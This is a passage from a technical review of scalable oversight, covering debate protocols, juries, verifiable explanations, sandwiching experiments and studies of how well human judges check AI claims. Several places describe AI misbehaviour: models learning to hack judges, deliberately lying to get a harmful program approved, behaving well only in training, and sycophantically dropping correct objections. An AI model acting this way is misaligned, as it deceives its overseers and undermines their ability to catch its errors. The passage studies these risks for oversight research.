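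Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Bob challenged one of *q* subclaims at random in each of *d* rounds, it would take about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to catch one flaw. The new game needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to produce a useful training signal. With 12 subclaims, five rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 250,000. But the bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. The game therefore needs arguments that split into very few subclaims at each step.

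The proof also assumes that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim, that she can find at least one stable way of breaking up the problem, and that the human's final judgement is correct. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues repaired the main theorem in a version dated July 2026 because an earlier definition of stability didn't work.

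Even if everything goes well, the guarantee holds only on average. The payoffs encourage Alice to learn to answer correctly, but the outcome of any one debate is only imperfectly correlated with the truth, which makes the guarantee less useful to someone who has to settle a particular dispute. The game also tends to reject unstable arguments, which keeps *f* low but lowers *h* too. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, which are often unstable, and use the new game for claims that rest on messier evidence.

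### Errors that many judges share

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human verdict, and the debaters are scored as if that verdict were true. If people reliably misjudge some kind of claim, Bob, the estimator, loses by giving the correct probability for it.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call for solutions to *judge hacking*, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, they also suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If judges' errors are systematic, the kind of mistake matters more than the number, because a judge who is right 95% of the time is still easy to beat if the debater can steer every dispute toward the cases the judge gets wrong.

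If each juror is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of seven about 13%. But if the debater finds a point on which 70% of people make the same mistake, adding jurors from that population raises the error rate, to 78% for a majority of three and 87% for a majority of seven.

So a jury needs people who make different mistakes, and Voudouris and colleagues warn about biases that jurors share. They leave open how much weight to give confident jurors, whether jurors should deliberate and whether to include AI models. They also argue for testing juries on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, rather than on typical ones. Carro and colleagues have since tried several kinds of jury, with mixed results, but their debaters had to argue for assigned statements, so they couldn't look for the jury's weaknesses.

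### Deciding only what can be checked

A third view is that a judge's ability to decide correctly depends on whether they can check the answer. Fok and Weld developed this view in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) to make sense of research on AI advice, in which a model recommends a decision, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. Some studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, while others found no benefit or more over-reliance. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

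If a model answers that there is a route through a maze but gives no explanation, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the route, you can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route, though. How much a drawn route helps also depends on the question. If you want to know which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them helps very little, but Fok and Weld predict that the shortest routes to all three would help.

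Their standard for whether an explanation helps is demanding. They look for *complementary performance*, where the person and the model together do better than either would alone. A person who can verify answers perfectly accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, so *h* is 100% and *f* is 0. If the model is right on a share *a* of questions, and the person would get a share *p* of the remaining ones right alone, then

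team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

In Fok and Weld's example, a model that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. A weaker judge has more to gain. Someone who scores 20% alone would reach 76% with a model that scores 70%.

Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow this. The explanations in these studies usually show which features influenced the model most, such as particular words in a review. That gives some information about the model but doesn't show whether its answer is right, because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. Whether highlighting text helps people check an answer depends on the task. A highlighted passage from a trusted source can verify the answer to a factual question, but highlighted words in a review can't verify that the review is positive overall. Sometimes nobody can check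 the answer at the time, as when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

They sort 29 earlier results on this basis. In five, including a maze study and Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, they judge that the explanations allowed verification, and the person and model together beat either alone. In three more, the pair also beat either alone, but it did so even when the model gave only its answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The other 21 show no verification, and the pair did not beat both the person and the model. In some of these, people did better with explanations than without, which had made the results look like successes. The model was much more accurate than the people in those studies, and the pair never overtook it, so people may simply have been agreeing with the model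 more often.

Fok and Weld sorted the studies into this pattern after the results were known. They admit that the theory may seem self-evident, and it would become circular if we counted an explanation as verifiable whenever it helped. A better test would be to rate how verifiable each explanation is before the experiment, then check whether the ratings predict the judges' discrimination.

Older research on human groups offers some independent support. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that a group working on a mathematical problem needed only one member with the right answer, if the answer was *demonstrable*. One condition for this is that the members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. Another is that the member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others. A weaker judge may not know enough to recognise the solution, and a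 dishonest model lacks the motivation to show it.

One objection is that a check can be useful without proving anything. Suppose a check exposes 30% of a model's incorrect claims and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct ones. The judge then accepts 95% of correct claims (*h*) and 70% of incorrect ones (*f*), so discrimination is 25 points. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims, the judge would be right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Fok and Weld accept much of this. They describe verification as a spectrum and think that even 90% of a route through a maze might help enough. In another of their examples, a model diagnoses lung cancer by pointing to something outside the lung. A doctor can see that the reasoning is bad, although the diagnosis might still be right.

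If partial checks count, the view that judges can decide only what they can check is closer to the optimists' view than it first appears. In the debate about Teena and Eddie, for example, reading one quoted sentence was a partial check.

How much partial checks help depends on where the errors are. If a model's mistakes are scattered randomly through its argument, a judge who checks a third of the argument will catch about a third of them. But if training rewards the model for passing that check, it may learn to make its mistakes in the other two thirds.

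### Where the three positions part

The optimists, the sceptics and those who think judges can decide only what they can check disagree on five main points:

1. *Does the human add anything?* If the model is right far more often than the judge, a judge who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would do better to accept them all. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. They think an uncertain person should rely on the model, even though it will occasionally be wrong, and that the person improves on it only where they can verify the answer. Optimists think that a judge can improve on the model more widely with help from an opponent.

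2. *Do explanations inform people or just persuade them?* Sceptics expect a good explanation to raise *h* and *f* together. Fok and Weld expect discrimination to improve only if the explanation makes the answer easier to check. The optimists' argument doesn't require explanations to work alone, since it relies on someone attacking them.

3. *Does an opponent help?* An opponent can reveal evidence that the first model left out. Sceptics reply that this fails when the opponent can't find the flaw, or when the judge doesn't understand the objection. On the conditional view, an opponent helps if the debate ends at something the judge can check.

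4. *Is a missing text a fair model of missing ability?* Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it provides missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, experiments with hidden stories may overstate how much debate helps elsewhere.

5. *What happens when training rewards approval?* Optimists expect competition to make honest arguments stronger, because lies are easier to attack. Sceptics expect models to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, gives some support to both. Debate made the models exploit the judge less than ordinary training did, but the researchers still expect debaters to end up hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict what they can do.

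## Whether a human verdict improves on accepting the model's answer

An overseer can accept every correction the model proposes instead of judging disputes. This policy takes no human time and gives the right answer as often as the model is right. A judge who is right in 75% of disputes therefore improves on it if the model is right in 50% of them, but does worse if the model is right in 90%.

### The break-even point

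The accuracy formula given earlier assumed that correct and incorrect claims were equally common. Without that assumption, it becomes

accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

Accepting everything scores *p*, so the judge does better when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *h*)

The left side is the share of disputes in which the judge catches a mistake by the model, and the right side is the share in which the judge rejects a good correction.

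Take a judge who accepts 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones, in disputes with only two possible answers:

| Model is right in | Judge's accuracy | Accepting every claim | Rejecting every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of disputes | 72% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 77% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 78% | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 79.5% | 95% | 5% |

The judge breaks even with automatic acceptance when *p* is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. Above that, the judge still catches 70% of the model's mistakes, but mistakes are so rare that the judge rejects more good corrections than bad ones. If the model is right in less than about 27% of disputes, the overseer would do better to always ignore the model.

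The break-even point depends on more than discrimination. The cautious judge and the trusting judge from the first section both had a discrimination of 30 points, but the cautious one breaks even at 64% and the trusting one at 71%. If *p* is 95%, a judge who catches 70% of mistakes must reject fewer than 4% of correct claims to improve on accepting the model's answer, which is a lot to expect of someone who couldn't have answered the question alone.

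*p* is easy to overestimate because it can be much lower than the model's overall accuracy. In most of the cases the model gets right, the human label is also right, so there is no dispute. Suppose there are two possible labels, the human's labels are right 85% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the model will correctly dispute 135 labels and wrongly dispute 85. So *p* is only 61%, and the judge in the table would improve on automatic acceptance by about 15 points. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, *p* rises to about 95%, and the same judge does worse than automatic acceptance.

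In the proof-grading experiment, if GPT-5.5 graded correctly, *p* was 40% for the proofs that the AI judges passed and the human failed, well within the range where a judge can help.

### Reasons to keep a judge anyway

An overseer might want a judge above the break-even point for several reasons. One is that the overseer usually doesn't know *p*. The judge's rulings can help to estimate it, provided that researchers have measured *h* and *f* on similar claims with known answers. The share of claims that the judge accepts is *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

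*p* = (share accepted − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If the judge in the table accepts 70% of a model's claims, then *p* is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 80%. That judge's rulings are slightly less accurate than automatic acceptance would be, but without them the overseer wouldn't have known how accurate automatic acceptance was. The reliability of the estimate depends on how closely the test claims resemble the real ones. The method fails if the judge can't tell true claims from false ones, because *h* and *f* are then equal.

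Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose the human has labelled a program unsafe and the model says that it is safe. Wrongly accepting the model's claim means running a harmful program, while wrongly rejecting it means discarding a good one. If the first mistake costs *c* times as much as the second, the judge is worth having when

*c* × (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *h*)

When *p* is 95%, the judge in the table is worth consulting if running a harmful program is at least five and a half times as bad as discarding a good one. When *p* is 99%, running a harmful program has to be about 28 times as bad, which is plainly the case for some programs.

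Finally, the model may be wrong on purpose. A model that wanted to get one harmful program approved could be right about everything else, so an excellent record would be no reassurance about that program. It would also choose a lie that the judge was likely to miss, so the *f* measured on honest mistakes would be too optimistic. Even a poor judge creates some risk for such a model, whereas automatic acceptance creates none at this stage. If the judge has a 10% chance of catching each lie, and the chances are independent, a model that lies ten times has a 65% chance of getting caught at least once.

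### Sandwiching experiments

Sandwiching experiments partly measure whether real people do better than automatic acceptance of the model's answer. Cotra's original proposal was more demanding than a quiz with an answer key. Bowman and colleagues explain it with her example about medical advice. A large language model was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it, and once they are convinced they have succeeded, doctors assess the result. If the advice is bad, the researchers improve the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to do the final assessment when a model outperforms every expert.

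Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version with ten people recruited by the data-labelling company Surge AI. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and the other five answered questions about QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit. Each person did 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model trained to be a helpful assistant, and then another 100 without it.

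Participants could ask the model anything. The model did not receive the MMLU question automatically, so they had to decide what to tell it. A reset button wiped the model's memory of the conversation but left the transcript on the participant's screen. At the end, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, then saw the correct answer.

In one MMLU question, a farmer sells land on condition that later owners build only single-family houses on plots of at least two acres, and the participant must name this type of provision. The participant described the sale and asked the model what the condition was. It answered "a restrictive covenant", which wasn't among the four options. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of the listed terms, then asked which would cover a restriction on plot size. The model chose "negative covenant". After another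 reset, the participant pasted in the whole question with its options and got the same answer, which was correct. MMLU conversations averaged about 11 turns and two resets.

The average accuracies were as follows:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
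| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best prompting method had the model reason step by step 20 times and used a second model to choose the most promising attempt. People using the model beat this method by about ten points on both MMLU and QuALITY, so they did better than they would have by accepting the model's answers. They fell well short of the experts, although the expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the one for QuALITY comes from people with no time limit.

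Some of the ten-point gain probably came from good questioning rather than good judgement. Bowman and colleagues noticed that simple strategies seemed to make the model argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when asked directly. The fairest comparison would be with accepting whatever the model concluded after the same questioning, and that gap may have been smaller. The experiment doesn't give *h* and *f* either, because participants pieced together an answer from many statements instead of accepting or rejecting a single claim.

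The sample was also only eight people. The researchers had excluded one participant from each group whose score without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) showed they weren't weaker than the model. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of weaker judges, but it makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is of no use.

The participants' notes suggest how they separated good answers from bad ones. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence how they read the facts. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see if the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Even without a quotation, a distinctive word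 in the model's answer, such as "Jupiter", was often enough to find the passage. They found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, where it tended to invent things.

The searches are checks in Fok and Weld's sense, and they may also work with a more capable model. The advice to trust facts and distrust arithmetic is based on the weaknesses of one model from 2022, so it may not apply to a more capable one.

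### How the participants went wrong

One participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The right answer was authoritarian. The participant did roughly what the others recommended, resetting the model and asking about the options one at a time. When asked about *laissez-faire* leadership, the model said the democratic group had been the most productive. After a reset, it denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work and credited a "participative" style instead. The participant chose democratic leadership. Resetting exposes mistakes that the model makes inconsistently, so it didn't expose this one, which the model repeated each time.

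With the model's help, participants' average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Accuracy rose too, so average confidence was roughly justified, but the most confident answers were wrong too often. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities each had given to an option, and on most questions the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%. Those answers were wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Multiplying probabilities makes sense if people's mistakes are independent, but all four had consulted the same model.

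The model also agreed too readily. It changed its assumptions when a participant corrected it, which helped if the participant had spotted a real mistake, but it also went along with misunderstandings. This matters for flagging because a model that drops a correct objection as soon as the human pushes back leaves the wrong label in place. The judge then rejects a correct claim that the model has stopped defending, which lowers *h*. When nobody corrected it, the model was reluctant to contradict what it had said earlier in the same conversation, so a participant who repeated a question without a reset learned little from getting the same answer.

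Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results weren't strong enough to justify using this method where the stakes are high. They also noted that revealing the right answers removed one of the main difficulties, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. Participants don't seem to have learned much from seeing the answers, since their accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions.

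Later experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues tested judges against consultants and debaters assigned to defend wrong answers. Others have since pooled results from many experiments on people working with AI, and these show how typical the ten-point gain was.

### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments are a fair guide to what a human verdict adds.

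The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, which makes studies with different scales comparable. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still much better than people alone. The second case resembles a weaker human judging a more capable model.

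The break-even condition predicts something like this, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to catch. But the judge's skill matters too, as an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how participants from the same pool used the same interface to work on different tasks, each time with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
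|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. For every 100 bird images, the AI made 27 mistakes, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them for the combined score to reach 90%. For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed at least four correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, weaker judges, who most need the AI's help, would be the worst at telling when it was wrong.

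Most of these systems were older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The first figure rests on 1,955 comparisons, but the second rests on only 171, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the studies and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The agreement with the earlier, manual analysis makes a large error less likely.

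Both analyses measured performance on the task, so they leave out other reasons for keeping a judge, such as catching a rare but disastrous mistake. Their experiments also varied enormously. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments and not chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular design. The losses were in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in disputes over labels. In tasks where people created something, such as a piece of writing, the average effect was slightly positive, although there were too few of these to rule out chance.

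### Learning when to trust the model

The sandwiching result on QuALITY is an exception to the pattern. The model alone scored 10 to 18 points higher than people alone, depending on how the researchers prompted it, but people using the model scored higher than either. One possible reason is that participants could question the model and search the story. Another is that they learned after each question whether they had been right.

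Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included any condition in which participants learned the right answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was, let alone what kinds of mistake it made.

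Humans and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone when people got feedback (*g* = 0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17). Both figures are compatible with no effect, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The contrast was much stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the result may be due to other features of the studies that gave feedback. In three studies that published data on individual cases, participants learned over time to side with a more accurate AI, but only when they had useful signals to learn from.

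Giving judges feedback requires someone who knows the right answers, and an overseer with access to those answers wouldn't need a weaker judge. The overseer could still train judges on cases that experts have settled and then move them to cases that nobody has settled. Whether the training would carry over depends on how similar the model's mistakes are in the two sets. A model that could tell training cases from real ones might behave well only in training.

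Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that the pessimism about human judgement is partly unfair, because in some experiments on AI advice even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have identified the right answer from the information provided. Failure in such an experiment doesn't show how well people judge when they have enough evidence. But overseers of more capable models may often lack enough evidence too, so these failures could still be a realistic guide to how they would perform.

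### Ruling on your own label

Vaccaro and colleagues note that people sometimes rely too much on AI and sometimes ignore it, for instance because they dislike automation in general. Someone whose own label is in dispute, like the program reviewer, has an extra reason to ignore the AI. Novaes Tump and colleagues (2018) studied groups of people and, in their title, blamed "over-reliance on personal information" for individuals' failure to benefit from a group's diversity. Berger and colleagues cite that study to support the idea that seeing the right answer after each case helps people identify reliable sources.

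Stubbornness lowers accuracy most when the model is usually right. Suppose the judge from the first table becomes more reluctant to give way once the label is their own, so that *h* falls from 80% to 60% and *f* falls from 30% to 10%. Discrimination is still 50 points, and accuracy is still 75% if the model is right in half the disputes. But if the model is right in 80% of them, accuracy falls from 78% to 66%, and the break-even point falls from 78% to 69%. A study with equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims would not show this drop in accuracy.

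Answering before seeing the model's answer also has an advantage. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people and AI do worse together when the AI presents its answer and reasons before the person has tried the problem. In flagging, the human has always tried the problem first. An overseer therefore has to weigh the benefit of a judge who has thought about the case independently against that of a judge who doesn't have an earlier answer to defend.

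One solution is to send the dispute to a second judge, who would have no stake in the first label and could label the case before seeing the model's claim. An experimenter could measure how much ownership matters by giving the same disputes to the original labelers and to new judges, then comparing *h* and *f*.

### Reviewing labels that models have flagged

The largest test of fresh judges comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten image, text and audio datasets that researchers use to train and evaluate AI models. For each dataset, a model predicted labels for examples it hadn't trained on. An algorithm used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong and flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred another label.

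Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then reviewed the flags. Each worker saw the example, the existing label and the model's preferred one, with clear examples of both categories for comparison. They could choose either label, both or neither. Five workers reviewed each flag independently, and the existing label was kept if at least three of them chose it.

Averaged over the ten datasets, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. This doesn't mean that the model's own answer was right 51% of the time, because often both labels applied, or neither, or the workers couldn't agree. Here is how the flags turned out in five of the datasets:

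| Dataset | Flags reviewed | Workers kept the existing label | Workers chose the model's label | Both, neither or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 25% | 42% | 33% |

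If the workers were right, letting the model override the ImageNet labels would have fixed 1,428 of them and spoiled 2,524. On MNIST it would have fixed 10 and spoiled 85. The workers chose the model's label in fewer than half of the flagged cases in each of the nine datasets with a full breakdown. This shows how low *p* can be when the existing labels are mostly good, and how much a human verdict can then add. It is not a criticism of the algorithm, which was meant to find suspicious labels, not replace them.

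All of this depends on the workers' rulings, so Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of ImageNet photographs. At least two experts looked at each one. They researched unfamiliar categories online, spent 67 seconds per image to the workers' five, and discussed the 23% of cases on which they disagreed until they reached a decision. For the flagged images that both groups had seen, the results were:

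| | Existing label right | Model's label right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 57.9% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Experts | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |

The two groups kept the existing label almost equally often, and Northcutt and colleagues conclude that non-experts can check labels well if they have a well-designed interface. The similar totals are encouraging, but the groups could still have disagreed about individual images, so the totals don't establish how often the workers were right.

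The workers accepted the model's label for 24.7% of the images and the experts for only 17.7%. Even if the workers accepted it every time the experts did, they also accepted it for another 7% of the images, where the experts thought it was wrong, so at least 28% of the workers' acceptances were mistakes by the experts' standard. Northcutt and colleagues found that workers tended to favour the model's label when the experts thought that neither label fitted, perhaps because the experts could think of a better one. A judge who treats a dispute as a choice between two answers may record the less bad one as correct.

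The experts' rulings aren't a perfect answer key either. Some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed on them. The workers were also only partly weaker judges, because anyone can recognise most of the objects in these photographs, and the example pictures supplied much of the knowledge they lacked. Examples would probably be less help to someone judging a proof.

Judges can also rule only on the disputes a model raises. The algorithm flagged 11% of the ImageNet photographs, and the experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels they reviewed. They also reviewed 1,000 unflagged photographs and found problems with 16% of those labels, though in more than half of these cases the existing label was right and another one also applied. Because most photographs were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that close to 20% of the dataset's labels are faulty. The flags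 had uncovered faults in 6%, so perfect rulings on every flag would have left most of the faulty labels in place.

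## Whether explanations help judges or only make them agree

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's correct claims and 30% of its incorrect ones. The developer then has the model explain each claim, and the judge starts accepting 85% of the correct claims and 45% of the incorrect ones. Both *h* and *f* have risen by 15 points, so discrimination is still 40 points. But if the model is right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy has gone up by nine points:

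before: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70

after: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.79

A study could accurately report this improvement, but the developer could have got the same result by telling the judge to be more trusting. Accepting every claim without using a judge would have done slightly better, scoring 80%.

In general, when a judge becomes more willing to accept claims,

change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in *h*) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in *f*)

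If *h* and *f* both rise by 15 points, the judge's accuracy rises by nine points when the model is right 80% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by nine points when it is right 20% of the time. A model is usually right less often in disputes than overall. The model in the earlier example was right 90% of the time overall but in only 61% of disputes, where the judge would gain only about three points. So we can learn little about disputes from a study of explanations unless it separately reports how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

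### An AI about as accurate as its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight studies in which explanations had seemed to help people make decisions. In all eight, the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve a lot just by agreeing with it more often.

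To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues picked test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an ordinary person. In two of the three tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people in a pilot study scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. The third task was 20 logical reasoning questions from the entrance test for American law schools, where the AI scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for reaching a score they couldn't get by copying the AI.

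Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation, which came in several versions:

- One version explained only the answer that the AI recommended.
- Another also explained the AI's second choice.
- An "adaptive" version explained the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words that had most influenced the AI or, in one condition, a phrase that a researcher had chosen. No automatic method could explain the law school questions well enough, so a researcher wrote arguments of up to two sentences, based on a test preparation book. The arguments for wrong options had the same tone as those for right ones.

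Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence improved people's scores on every task. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI, which scored 84% by itself. Also showing people explanations for the recommendations did not significantly improve their scores on any task. With explanations, they scored 88% on beer reviews.

That flat result combines two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Each beer review has only two possible labels, so *h* and *f* both rose on that task. Bansal and colleagues plotted these results without printing the figures, but the relative size of the two rises can be estimated. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, each extra point of *h* adds 0.84 points to accuracy and each extra point of *f* subtracts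 0.16, so *f* has to rise about five times as much as *h* for the effects to cancel out. If the overall score really was unchanged, explanations made people worse at discriminating between right and wrong recommendations. The rises may have been small, though, and some of the cancelling out could be chance.

The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people could easily judge most of the reviews the AI got wrong. One participant said they followed the AI's advice for a few rounds, got two answers wrong, and then read every review carefully. This is encouraging for judges who get feedback and can recognise the AI's mistakes, but a weaker judge would often be unable to recognise them.

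When the AI's second choice was explained as well, people were less likely to follow its mistakes but also less likely to accept its correct answers, and overall accuracy was no better. The adaptive version had the same problem. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but it was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was least confident. A person who doubts the AI on those reviews could wrongly reject 18 correct answers and fix at most 7 mistakes, and still has to work out which are which.

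Participants rarely used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues sorted 409 written accounts of how people had worked with it. In 138, people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check its reasoning. On beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI useful when a researcher had written the explanations, against 57% when they saw only its confidence. Their decisions were no more accurate, so how helpful people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

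Participants also saw the AI's answer before trying the problem, so explanations may have influenced them more than they would in flagging. Bansal and colleagues didn't test having participants try the problem first.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can offer more of an argument than a highlighted word, because they can write fluent paragraphs that quote sources and explain the reasoning. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such paragraphs help people check facts. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia to fool other people, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons," which is true. Each of 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

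One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found on Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with a short explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written after reading the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Explanations looked like the better tool because people took one minute per claim with them, compared with two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

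Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. Their figures show how often each group agreed with ChatGPT's verdict, including the two groups that never saw it:

| What people saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points | 59% |
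| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 points | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points | 74% |

People who read the explanations were almost exactly as accurate overall as people who read the paragraphs. But they agreed with ChatGPT 8 percentage points more often when it was right and 19 points more often when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. Accepting all its verdicts would therefore have been more accurate than either group. By these figures, the paragraphs would have led to better judgments if ChatGPT had been right on less than about 70% of the claims, and a model may be right that rarely in disputes.

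People who read the explanations still told true claims from false ones better than people who saw only the claims, so they did more than agree blindly. Some of the improvement may have come from the verdict itself, since no group saw a verdict without an explanation. Each group also had only 16 people, and a typical participant would have seen only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong. When people described how they had decided, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

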